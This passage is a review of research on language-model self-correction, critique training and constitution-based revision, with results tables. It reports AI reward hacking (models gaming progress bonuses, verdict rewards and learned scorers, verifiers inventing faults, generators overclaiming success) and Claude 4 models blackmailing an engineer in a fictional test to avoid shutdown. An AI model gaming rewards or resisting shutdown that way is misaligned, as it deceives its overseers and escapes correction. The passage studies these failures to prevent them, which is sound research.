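*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found the opposite. Successive attempts beat independent ones in 43 of 45 comparisons with equal token limits. With six attempts, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% on a 2025 mathematics contest by building on its earlier work and 30.0% by voting among independent answers. However, each attempt could use only 4,096 tokens, and Jin and colleagues' models often needed 5,000 to 20,000 for similar problems. Many independent attempts probably reached the limit before finishing, while a successive attempt could continue from where the last one stopped. If so, the result is good evidence for continuing unfinished work, but not for revising a finished answer.

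Refining and voting can also work together. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions, put each through four rounds of critique and correction, and then took a vote. On MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.4% with a plain vote to 58.0%, and that of the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B from 79.0% to 81.6%. The written critiques contributed little, since the smaller model still reached 55.6% without them.

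The two methods voted over the same number of solutions but used different amounts of computation. Each round of refinement took three calls to the model, so the refined vote needed 104 calls per problem and the plain vote 8. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the plain vote with as many calls. They argue that extra samples mostly repeat existing lines of reasoning, since 32 samples on one contest contained only about 2.5 distinct approaches on average. Refinement might therefore still do better at equal computation, but a fair test would compare it with a vote among about 100 independent solutions.

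Voting is the better first choice for short answers that software can compare, unless a model cannot finish the problem in one attempt. It is much harder to apply to an essay or a large program because independent attempts rarely match. A developer then has to choose one version or combine several, and someone must again be able to judge the work.

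## Training models to criticise and to correct themselves

Rewording a request for revision tends to raise or lower the recovery rate and the harm rate together. Training changes the model itself, so it could raise the recovery rate while lowering the harm rate. Developers can train the reviser, the critic or one model that plays both roles. Each approach requires examples for the model to imitate or a score for it to maximise.

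### Why imitating corrections falls short

The obvious method is supervised fine-tuning on examples that pair a wrong draft with a right revision. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried two versions on competition mathematics with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, STaR, the model answered each problem twice, and the researchers kept only the cases where the second answer corrected the first. In the second, Pair-SFT, they matched wrong answers with separately written right answers to the same problem. They also added pairs of right answers to each set, to teach the model to keep right answers unchanged.

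The table gives percentages on 500 test problems. The recovery and harm rates are calculated from the reported numbers of changed answers. The last row is for SCoRe, the researchers' own method.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| STaR, extended | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
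| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

At best, imitation taught the model to make fewer correct answers wrong on its second attempt. It hardly improved the model's ability to fix wrong answers, and with the extended Pair-SFT set, the second attempt never changed whether an answer was correct.

One reason is that the errors in the examples come from the model as it was before training, and training changes which mistakes it makes. As fine-tuning went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones. Kumar told VentureBeat, in *DeepMind's SCoRe shows LLMs can use their internal knowledge*, that a model may finish training able to fix the base model's mistakes but unable to detect its own. A test on computer code showed the same pattern. Pair-SFT raised a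 model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the model revised its own programs, accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

The other reason is that the model can learn to make no real change. The fine-tuned models often returned their first answer unedited. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", and it can occur even when the training examples are up to date. Fine-tuning shrank the blind spot in Tsui's experiment, but that test used inserted errors.

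### SCoRe

Reinforcement learning solves the first problem because the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes, but it doesn't automatically solve the second. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by improving its answer between attempts or by getting the answer right at once and repeating it. Only improving between attempts teaches it to revise usefully. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model over two attempts, both attempts became more accurate but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

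SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, makes the second strategy less attractive. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong. In the first stage, the algorithm maximises the average of

$$r_2-\beta D$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's first attempts have drifted from those of the original model, and $\beta$ is a large enough weight to keep them close. The first attempt can hardly improve, so the model has to earn its reward by improving the second.

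The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. The second attempt earns

$$r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, ideally above 1. With $\alpha=2$, the rewards are:

| First and second attempts | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 3 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −2 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |

Spoiling a right answer now brings a large penalty. But with the bonus, a repaired answer earns 3 in total and a right answer left alone earns only 2, so a model trained on the total could learn to get its first answer wrong. This would be reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the score. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) warns of the same danger when training rewards only the difference between attempts. It notes that SCoRe calculates the reward for each attempt separately,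 so the first gets no credit for the later bonus, and also penalises drift from the original model. Small models have trouble learning under that penalty, so the paper proposes a different reward for them.

The main result for SCoRe is a gain of 15.6 percentage points in self-correction on mathematics. Before training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points from its first attempt to its second; after training, it rose by 4.4. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On the 500 test problems, the trained model corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones.

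A stricter comparison is with a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer once, which got 61.8% right. SCoRe's second attempt beat this by 2.6 points, but SCoRe used roughly twice the computation. Leaving out the first stage lowered SCoRe's final accuracy from 64.4% to 61.4%, and leaving out the bonus lowered it to 62.6%. The benefit was larger for code, where accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, compared with 53.7% to 56.7% before training.

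With SCoRe, revising answers also raised accuracy more than generating the same number of extra independent answers, which is usually not the case for untrained revision. With a budget of 32 answers per problem, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. However, Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one revision, so later rounds may help less.

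### Checking before revising

A model trained with SCoRe writes a second answer whether or not the first needs one. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had the model judge its own answer first and revise only if it judged the answer wrong. Training gives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 1 for each accurate verdict, plus a bonus for improvement like SCoRe's, and needs no separate first stage. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B.

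| Training | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on one answer | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on two answers | 35.8 | 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| PAG | 36.3 | 38.3 |

PAG's lead over SCoRe is under one point, and the researchers used their own implementation of SCoRe because the original code was not public. The stronger evidence for checking answers before revising them is that when the researchers made PAG revise every answer, the model again learned to leave its answers unchanged.

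Training raised the accuracy of the model's verdicts on its own answers from 47.5% to 90.7%. The share of right answers it recognised rose from 57.8% to 94.2%, and the share of wrong answers it recognised rose from 14.3% to 76.4%. Random verdicts would give two shares that add up to about 100%, but the untrained model's add up to only 72.1%, so many of its verdicts were probably unreadable, and part of the gain is likely to be better formatting. Still, using the trained verdicts to choose among several answers beat a majority vote by about 1 to 1.5 points, whereas prompted models usually do worse than a vote.

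Other successors change the training method. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues first fine-tune a model on examples of checking and correcting, then apply reinforcement learning. *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (2025) extends training to several revisions, guided by another model's feedback. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews this work and credits reinforcement learning, rather than fine-tuning, with making self-correction usable. It also reports that repeated refinement can become unstable, as it did with the ReVISE method.

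### Second thoughts in reasoning models

Reasoning models can learn to check themselves even when they aren't rewarded for checking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pre-trained model without any examples of reasoning. A program rewarded only correct final answers and the correct format.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the others:

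$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the correct format, each right answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the whole text of each right answer more probable and that of each wrong answer less probable, including any passages that recheck a step. If answers with such passages are right more often, rechecking becomes more common.

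During DeepSeek's training, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The count of ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became much more common after step 8,000, which DeepSeek presents as an "aha moment". But the answers were also getting longer, which gave every word more chances to appear, and DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, close to the sudden rise in "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a study that found self-reflection before reinforcement learning had begun. Training probably made existing self-reflection more frequent, and word counts don't measure whether it corrects anything.

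*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models. The researchers used another model to mark every place where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks to be correct. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection, and checked whether each later answer differed from the one before.

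More than 90% of reflections either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. In most cases, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures do not show that all self-checking is useless. If a model fixes a slip before reaching its first answer, the study counts the fix as part of the first try. Corrections were also rare partly because the first answer was often already right. And a few points can matter when accuracy is high. Stopping one model early, with a rule that allowed more reflection on some problems, cut its token use by 24.5% but lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%, or about a fifth more wrong answers.

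Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from training on reflection. They took the same kind of solutions, cut them off after the first, second and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, and fine-tuned two models on each version with equal numbers of training tokens. Models trained on the longest version were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, raising the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points and the gain from reflection by 0.3 and 0.1.

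Even training on examples of successful correction did not teach the models to correct themselves. The researchers varied the share of training solutions that contained such a correction from 0% to 100%, and the models' chance of changing a wrong answer to a right one stayed at roughly 4% to 6%. This agrees with the SCoRe experiments on imitation and fits the 2026 tests by Phan and colleagues, in which reasoning models often recovered from inserted mistakes but rarely from their own.

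### Scoring a critique

A critique is harder to score than a final answer, which is either right or wrong, because there is no known correct critique to compare it with. One option is to ask a judge which of two critiques is better, but the judge may prefer a long, confident critique that doesn't help a reviser. Another option is to score the critique by the revision it leads to.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, do this with a method called RCO. For each draft $y_0$, a critic writes four critiques, and the draft's author writes five revisions in response to each one. A judge model compares each revision with the draft, giving 1 if it prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the draft. The critique's utility is the average:

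$$CU=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}PS(y_j,y_0)$$

Here $M$ is the number of revisions and $PS$ is the judge's score. The judge makes each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, because the order can influence its choice. If it prefers the revision in seven of the ten comparisons, calls two ties and prefers the draft in one, the utility is 0.8. Training then makes critiques with high utility more probable.

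The table compares ways of training Llama 3 8B as a critic. Five Llama models wrote the drafts and revisions. GPT-4 judged the results in the first column of figures, which covers dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. The other two columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Critic | Utility × 100 | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | 42.1 | 17.1 |
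| Revision without a critic | 72.6 | 54.4 | 22.9 |
| Untrained critic | 75.8 | 58.1 | 25.4 |
| Trained on the critiques a judge preferred | 72.9 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| RCO | 84.3 | 71.0 | 32.3 |

Training on preferred critiques made the critic worse by two of the three measures. When people compared the two trained critics, they preferred RCO's critiques (38.0% to 29.5%, with the rest ties) and preferred the revisions that followed them by a much larger margin (47.5% to 27.0%). The critic trained on a judge's preferences wrote thorough analyses but vague suggestions. RCO's utility score also has a weakness, because a critic could score highly by solving the problem and giving the reviser an answer to copy. Some of the weaker Llama models may have benefited from this.

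Rewarding improvement also gives the critic little direct guidance on whether the draft is correct. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics for a fixed generator and compared three rewards based on the revised answer. The first was 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one. The second was the revision's score minus the draft's score. The third was 1 for correcting a wrong draft, 0.2 for keeping a correct one and 0 otherwise.

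The first two rewards made critics too conservative: they preserved correct drafts but repaired few wrong ones. These two rewards should have similar effects because the critic cannot change the draft, so subtracting the draft's score does not affect which critique of it is best. The third reward made critics too aggressive.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a critic cannot tell right drafts from wrong ones and must either object to all of them or to none. Compared with approving everything, objecting to everything changes the average of the first reward by as much as it changes accuracy, which is again $(1-A)R-AH$, with $A$ the share of right drafts. It changes the average of the third reward by

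$$(1-A)R-0.2AH$$

If 80% of the drafts are right, $R$ is 30% and $H$ is 20%, the first expression is −0.10 and the second is +0.028. The first reward therefore favours silence, while the third favours constant objections, even though they lower accuracy by 10 points. To do better than either, a critic needs to learn to tell right drafts from wrong ones.

Critique-RL trains a critic in two stages, starting with judging whether a draft is correct. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the draft is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the second, the reward is 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, and a penalty keeps the critic close to its stage-one version. The table gives results on competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B as both the critic and the model that writes and revises the drafts. CTRL, an earlier method, rewards the critic only for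 the outcome of the revision.

| Training of the critic | Accuracy after revision | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9 | – |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| Reward for the outcome (CTRL) | 46.1 | 69.3 |
| Reward for the verdict (stage one) | 45.9 | 78.7 |
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 |

The two kinds of reward worked about equally well alone and better together. Using both stages with a 7-billion-parameter model gave 58.4%, compared with 53.9% for CTRL and 45.7% with no critic. A second round of both stages raised the smaller model's score to 51.0%. The researchers reported the best result from each training run, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

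### DeepSeekMath-V2

A critic can give the right verdict for the wrong reasons. This matters most for proofs, where the reader needs the reasoning and there may be no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a system that rewards a critic for naming faults that exist as well as for reaching the right verdict. A verifier criticises proofs, a meta-verifier checks the critiques, and a generator writes proofs and assesses them.

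The researchers collected 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians gave a sample of the proofs a score $s$: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and predicts a score $s'$. Its first reward was

$$R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}},\qquad R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

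where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 if it does not. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof therefore earns 0.5.

This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0 and the verifier gives it 0, the verifier earns the full reward even if it invented every fault in its list. To close the loophole, mathematicians also scored the verifier's critiques on whether the faults were real and justified the predicted score. The researchers trained the meta-verifier on these judgements and added its score, $R_{\text{meta}}$, to the verifier's reward:

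$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms of the reward are multiplied together, a critique that gives the right score but invents faults now gets no reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality ratings. The rise shows that training achieved its aim, but it would be stronger evidence of better critiques if mathematicians had scored them before and after training.

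#### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The generator had a problem of its own. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same output, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had it submit a proof $Y$ with a self-assessment $Z$, and rewarded both:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z),\qquad R_Z=R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\times R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

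$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, also used as $s$ here, and $s'$ is the score the generator gives its own proof. The table assumes the correct format and a well-justified assessment whenever the two scores match.

| Proof deserves | Generator claims | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.62 |
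| 0 | 0 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |

A generator that cannot find a proof gets the highest reward by reporting that it failed. Deliberately writing a bad proof and accurately reporting its faults would earn less than a sound proof, which receives at least 0.76. The most reliable way to raise the reward is to look for faults and fix them before submitting.

The formula does not reward the generator for expressing finer degrees of doubt, though. Suppose the proof is sound with probability $p$ and otherwise worthless. Claiming that it is sound earns $p$ on average, and claiming that it is worthless earns $0.76p+0.24(1-p)$. The first is larger whenever $p$ is above 0.5, so the generator should claim a perfect score whether it is 60% or 99% sure of its proof.

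#### Labelling without mathematicians

As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new practice material. Scoring every proof by hand would have been slow, so the researchers automated it:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier examines each critique that reports a fault, several times over. A critique counts as valid if most of these examinations confirm it.
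3. If enough valid critiques agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique reports a valid fault, the proof gets 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard it or send it to a mathematician.

Like OSVerify, this procedure relies on a fault being easier to confirm than to find. It replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

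#### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then kept the 64 best proofs and paired each with eight critiques, preferably ones that reported faults. For each proof-critique pair, it wrote a new proof. The search ran for up to 16 rounds and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians marked the results.

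| Contest | Result | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90 that year. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its own work. A verifier that approved whatever the generator wrote could not have done this. However, the results come from the whole system using very large amounts of computation, so they do not show how much meta-verification contributed.

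### When critic and generator learn together

Training the two roles together lets each provide practice for the other, but it also lets a mistake in one role's reward distort the other. In PAG, a verdict of "wrong" triggers another attempt, which may earn more reward. When Jiang and colleagues let the rewards for later answers count towards earlier verdicts, the model learned to call every answer wrong, including correct ones. Rewarding each verdict only for its own accuracy prevented this, so PAG keeps the two kinds of reward separate.

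Learned scorers are another weak point. DeepSeek avoided them when training R1-Zero to reason because models tend to exploit them in long training runs. It did use one for general helpfulness when training R1, and in one run the scorer's ratings kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. As a precaution, the company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Those ratings were of answers, but critiques can also get high ratings without being useful, as the thorough but vague ones in the RCO experiment did. A meta-verifier is also a learned scorer, so a critic could come to exploit it too.

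Shared blind spots are harder to detect because the training signal does not change. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the generator starts each round from the verifier's weights, and in the last rounds the system labels its own training data. If every critique misses the same flaw, the proof gets a score of 1. The verifier then learns to accept such proofs, and the generator learns to write more of them. Extra critiques may not help much, as Nie and colleagues found with repeated reviews by one model.

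The mathematicians' marks suggest that this did little damage on competition problems, where the system also began with many expert scores. The training signal for PAG and Critique-RL is even more reliable, because a program compares their answers with known solutions throughout training. Essays and advice have no known solutions, so RCO relies on a model's preferences. It worked about as well when the critic itself judged the revisions as when a stronger model did. GPT-4 scored the final results, so the critic had not just learned to meet its own standards. But the researchers collected the training data only once. If a critic judged the revisions used to train it over many rounds, its errors could accumulate unless people or an independent model checked the results.

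## Revising answers against written principles

Advice can be accurate but unacceptable, such as correct instructions for a crime. When there is no known solution to check a draft against, developers can write down a principle, such as a rule against helping with anything illegal, and have a critic compare the draft with it. Training a model on the revised answers teaches it to follow the principle in its first drafts too. Critique and revision can therefore change a model's standard for a good answer as well as its accuracy.

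In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method and called the list of principles a constitution. Their earlier assistant, trained on human ratings, often gave a stock refusal to sensitive questions because the raters had rewarded evasive answers. They wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why, and they wanted to train it without people labelling harmful answers.

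### The two phases of Constitutional AI

The researchers began with a model that they had trained only to be helpful, so it would usually assist with harmful requests as well. The first phase runs as follows:

1. The model receives a request written to provoke a harmful answer. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi.
2. It writes a draft, which recommends an app for the purpose.
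3. The software draws one of 16 principles at random. Each pairs an instruction for the critique with one for the revision. Here, the first asks for ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and the second asks the model to remove such content.
4. The model writes a critique: hacking into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
5. It writes a revision, which advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
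6. The revision becomes the new draft, and the software draws another principle. This continues for four revisions.
7. The researchers pair the original request with each revision, leave out the drafts and critiques, and fine-tune a pre-trained model on the pairs.

They used 182,831 harmful requests, about three-quarters of them written by a model, and added ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. The training pairs contain no critiques, so the finished model learns to give the revised kind of answer straight away but doesn't learn to criticise, unlike the models in SCoRe's successors that judge their own drafts.

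In the second phase, answers are compared instead of rewritten. The model from the first phase writes two answers to each request, and another model chooses between them using a randomly drawn principle, such as preferring the answer a wise and polite person would be more likely to give. These choices are used to train a preference model, and its score for an answer serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. When the comparing model reasoned step by step, it assigned a probability near 100% to whichever answer it chose. The researchers had to keep these probabilities between 40% and 60%, because the model trained with reinforcement learning otherwise gave more extreme answers.

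### What the 2022 experiments found

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of each revision with preference models trained on human ratings. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers also read the answers and found that the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones changed little. They warned that the models' scores are less reliable when they are high, so the later gains are uncertain.

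Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness score. The researchers expected a longer list to make the answers more varied, which helps reinforcement learning, but they did not measure this. They also tried leaving out the critique and asking directly for a revision. Small models did better with the critique, but it made no noticeable difference to large ones.

Human raters judged the model from the first phase alone less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also judged it less helpful than either. Adding the second phase produced a model that was less harmful than those trained on human ratings, with little loss of helpfulness.

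The rating process favoured this result, because raters were instructed to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were harmless. The model trained on human ratings of harm had learned from people who often rewarded evasion. Some models given too much reinforcement learning also became harsh, or told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to unrelated questions.

These results come from models of up to 52 billion parameters that are now four years old. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated both phases with Llama 3 8B, using GPT-4o to compare the answers. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the average score for ordinary conversation also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of that loss was in the second turn of the conversation.

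The finished model also sometimes kept repeating its closing pleasantries. Zhang traced this to revisions that ended in strings of emoji. The principles were about harm, so nothing in the procedure removed the emoji, and the training reinforced them along with the safer content. Developers therefore need to check revised answers for faults that the principles do not cover.

### Later training on written principles

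A model trained with Constitutional AI never has to read the principles, since they only shape its training data and rewards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to teach a reasoning model the text of a safety policy. The developers add the relevant policy to each request, have the model write reasoning that refers to it, and then delete the policy from the request before fine-tuning. The model must therefore learn to recall the policy. The developers then apply reinforcement learning, using a scorer that can read the policy.

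In one example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask how to take payments that the police cannot trace to them. OpenAI's o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, recognises the trick, applies the policy and refuses. It resisted such attempts better than GPT-4o and models from two other companies, and it refused fewer harmless requests. These models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. The method has no separate stage of critique and revision, because the model consults the policy before it answers.

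Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, learned partly from what the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) calls a "self-critique" reward, a descendant of Constitutional AI's second phase. For tasks such as creative writing, the model writes several answers and compares them in pairs against rubrics (written criteria for a good answer). Some rubrics state the company's general values, some guard against tricks for raising the score, and people wrote others for particular kinds of request. The rankings become the reward, and the model does not revise its answers.

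Moonshot kept training the critic on tasks that a program can check, so that its standards would keep up as the model's answers changed. This assumes that learning to judge mathematics, for example, also makes the critic better at judging stories. The assumption is hard to test because stories have no known answers to compare the critic's choices with.

Anthropic has replaced its 16 short principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. The document is 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

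Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, also relied on revision when they tried to correct a fault in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude wrote and improved the users' requests, then drafted answers. A new instance of Claude then read each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow that section more closely.

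The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three fictional tests, where an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
| Advice to users | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without improving the requests | 2% |
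| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

Examples of good behaviour had little effect unless they included good reasons for it. The advice lost nearly all its benefit without the final rewrite, even though the constitution had also guided the first drafts. This is strong evidence for revising training data with a capable model. The researchers expect that newer models could combine some steps, perhaps drafting and rewriting in one step.

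*Beyond Preferences* (2026) stays closer to the 2022 procedure. A model criticises an answer against one principle and lists the required changes, and a reviser may use only that critique. The revised answers become training data for a small Mistral model.

### Whether the model understands the principle

A model that can interpret a principle may still fail to apply it to its own draft. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 harmful requests. They first removed the models' tendency to refuse by suppressing one direction in the models' activations. Each model then drafted, criticised and revised its answers.

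Two models based on Llama became much less harmful. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Yet all four scored fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety, so they could recognise harm when given options. Llama 3.1, by contrast, often identified the harm but only added warnings and left the dangerous content in place.

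Suppressing refusals probably damaged some models more than others. Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, because it almost always answered that nothing was wrong. An undamaged Qwen might be a better critic. Bai and colleagues had found that larger models identified harm more reliably, and that reasoning step by step improved this further.

Models may also interpret the same principle differently. *CAPE* (2025) reports that different models' critiques agreed 67% of the time under natural-language principles, compared with 99.7% for rules that a program can execute. CAPE is a method based on executable rules, which suit only properties that software can check. Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, because people also disagree about what counts as harmful.

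More precise principles could reduce it. *Statutory AI* (2026) compared general principles with legal norms over four rounds of critique and revision, without training. According to two judge models, general principles reduced the share of failing answers by at least 42 percentage points and legal norms by at least 52. *C3AI* (2025) found that principles match human preferences better when they are worded positively and describe behaviour rather than character traits. Its training did not involve revising answers, so it is unclear whether such wording also improves critiques.

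*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can apply unfamiliar principles. Its method needs no training. A model drafts an answer with all the principles in its prompt, rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each one, and writes a critique and revision if any rating is below 3. The principles were demanding ones that the models had not been trained to follow, such as avoiding a human-centred view of the world. The table shows the percentage of judgements in which an answer violated a principle, for two sets of requests and principles.

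| Model | First set, draft | First set, final | Second set, draft | Second set, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

The models were given the same principles when they wrote the drafts, so many of the violations were failures to apply a principle rather than to understand it. GPT-4.1 judged the answers and agreed with people about violations at least as often as people agreed with one another.

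Revision helped less when the drafts already complied. With the familiar principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, GPT-4.1 mini's drafts had a violation rate of 0.27%. An adaptation of Self-Refine raised this to 0.60% after one cycle, while Reflect, which leaves acceptable drafts unchanged, lowered it to 0.20%. These small differences could be due to chance, but they match what the break-even formula would predict.

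### Whether the critique causes the change

A revised answer can be better than the draft even if the critique was wrong. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were usually less harmful than the drafts, possibly because the revision request already included an instruction to remove harmful content. A large model could follow that instruction without a critique, which would explain why leaving the critique out made so little difference.

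Critiques do have some influence on revisions, though, even when they are mistaken. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The model's first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. In the third round, the model's critique recommends adding that stealing is illegal, and the model revises a good answer that already said so. In the fourth, the model objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, whom the user never mentioned, and the final revision leaves out this accurate and relevant point.

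The critique may matter more for small models. Bilal and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where a written critique helped their smallest model most. It raised the model's score on a 2025 contest from 0% to 6.67%, a gain of only two problems out of 30.

The effect also depends on which model receives the critique. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), larger models followed identical critiques of their writing more closely than smaller ones did, and improved more. Larger critics did not reliably produce larger improvements. The link between closer adherence and greater improvement suggests that the critiques had an effect, but larger models may also be better at rewriting in general. A direct test would give the same model critiques of different faults in the same draft and check whether each revision addresses the fault identified.

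The experiment by Kutasov and colleagues shows the combined value of review and rewriting, but not the value of each, because omitting their final step removed both. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent. They can do so only if the model actually bases its revision on the critique.

### Whether the change carries over

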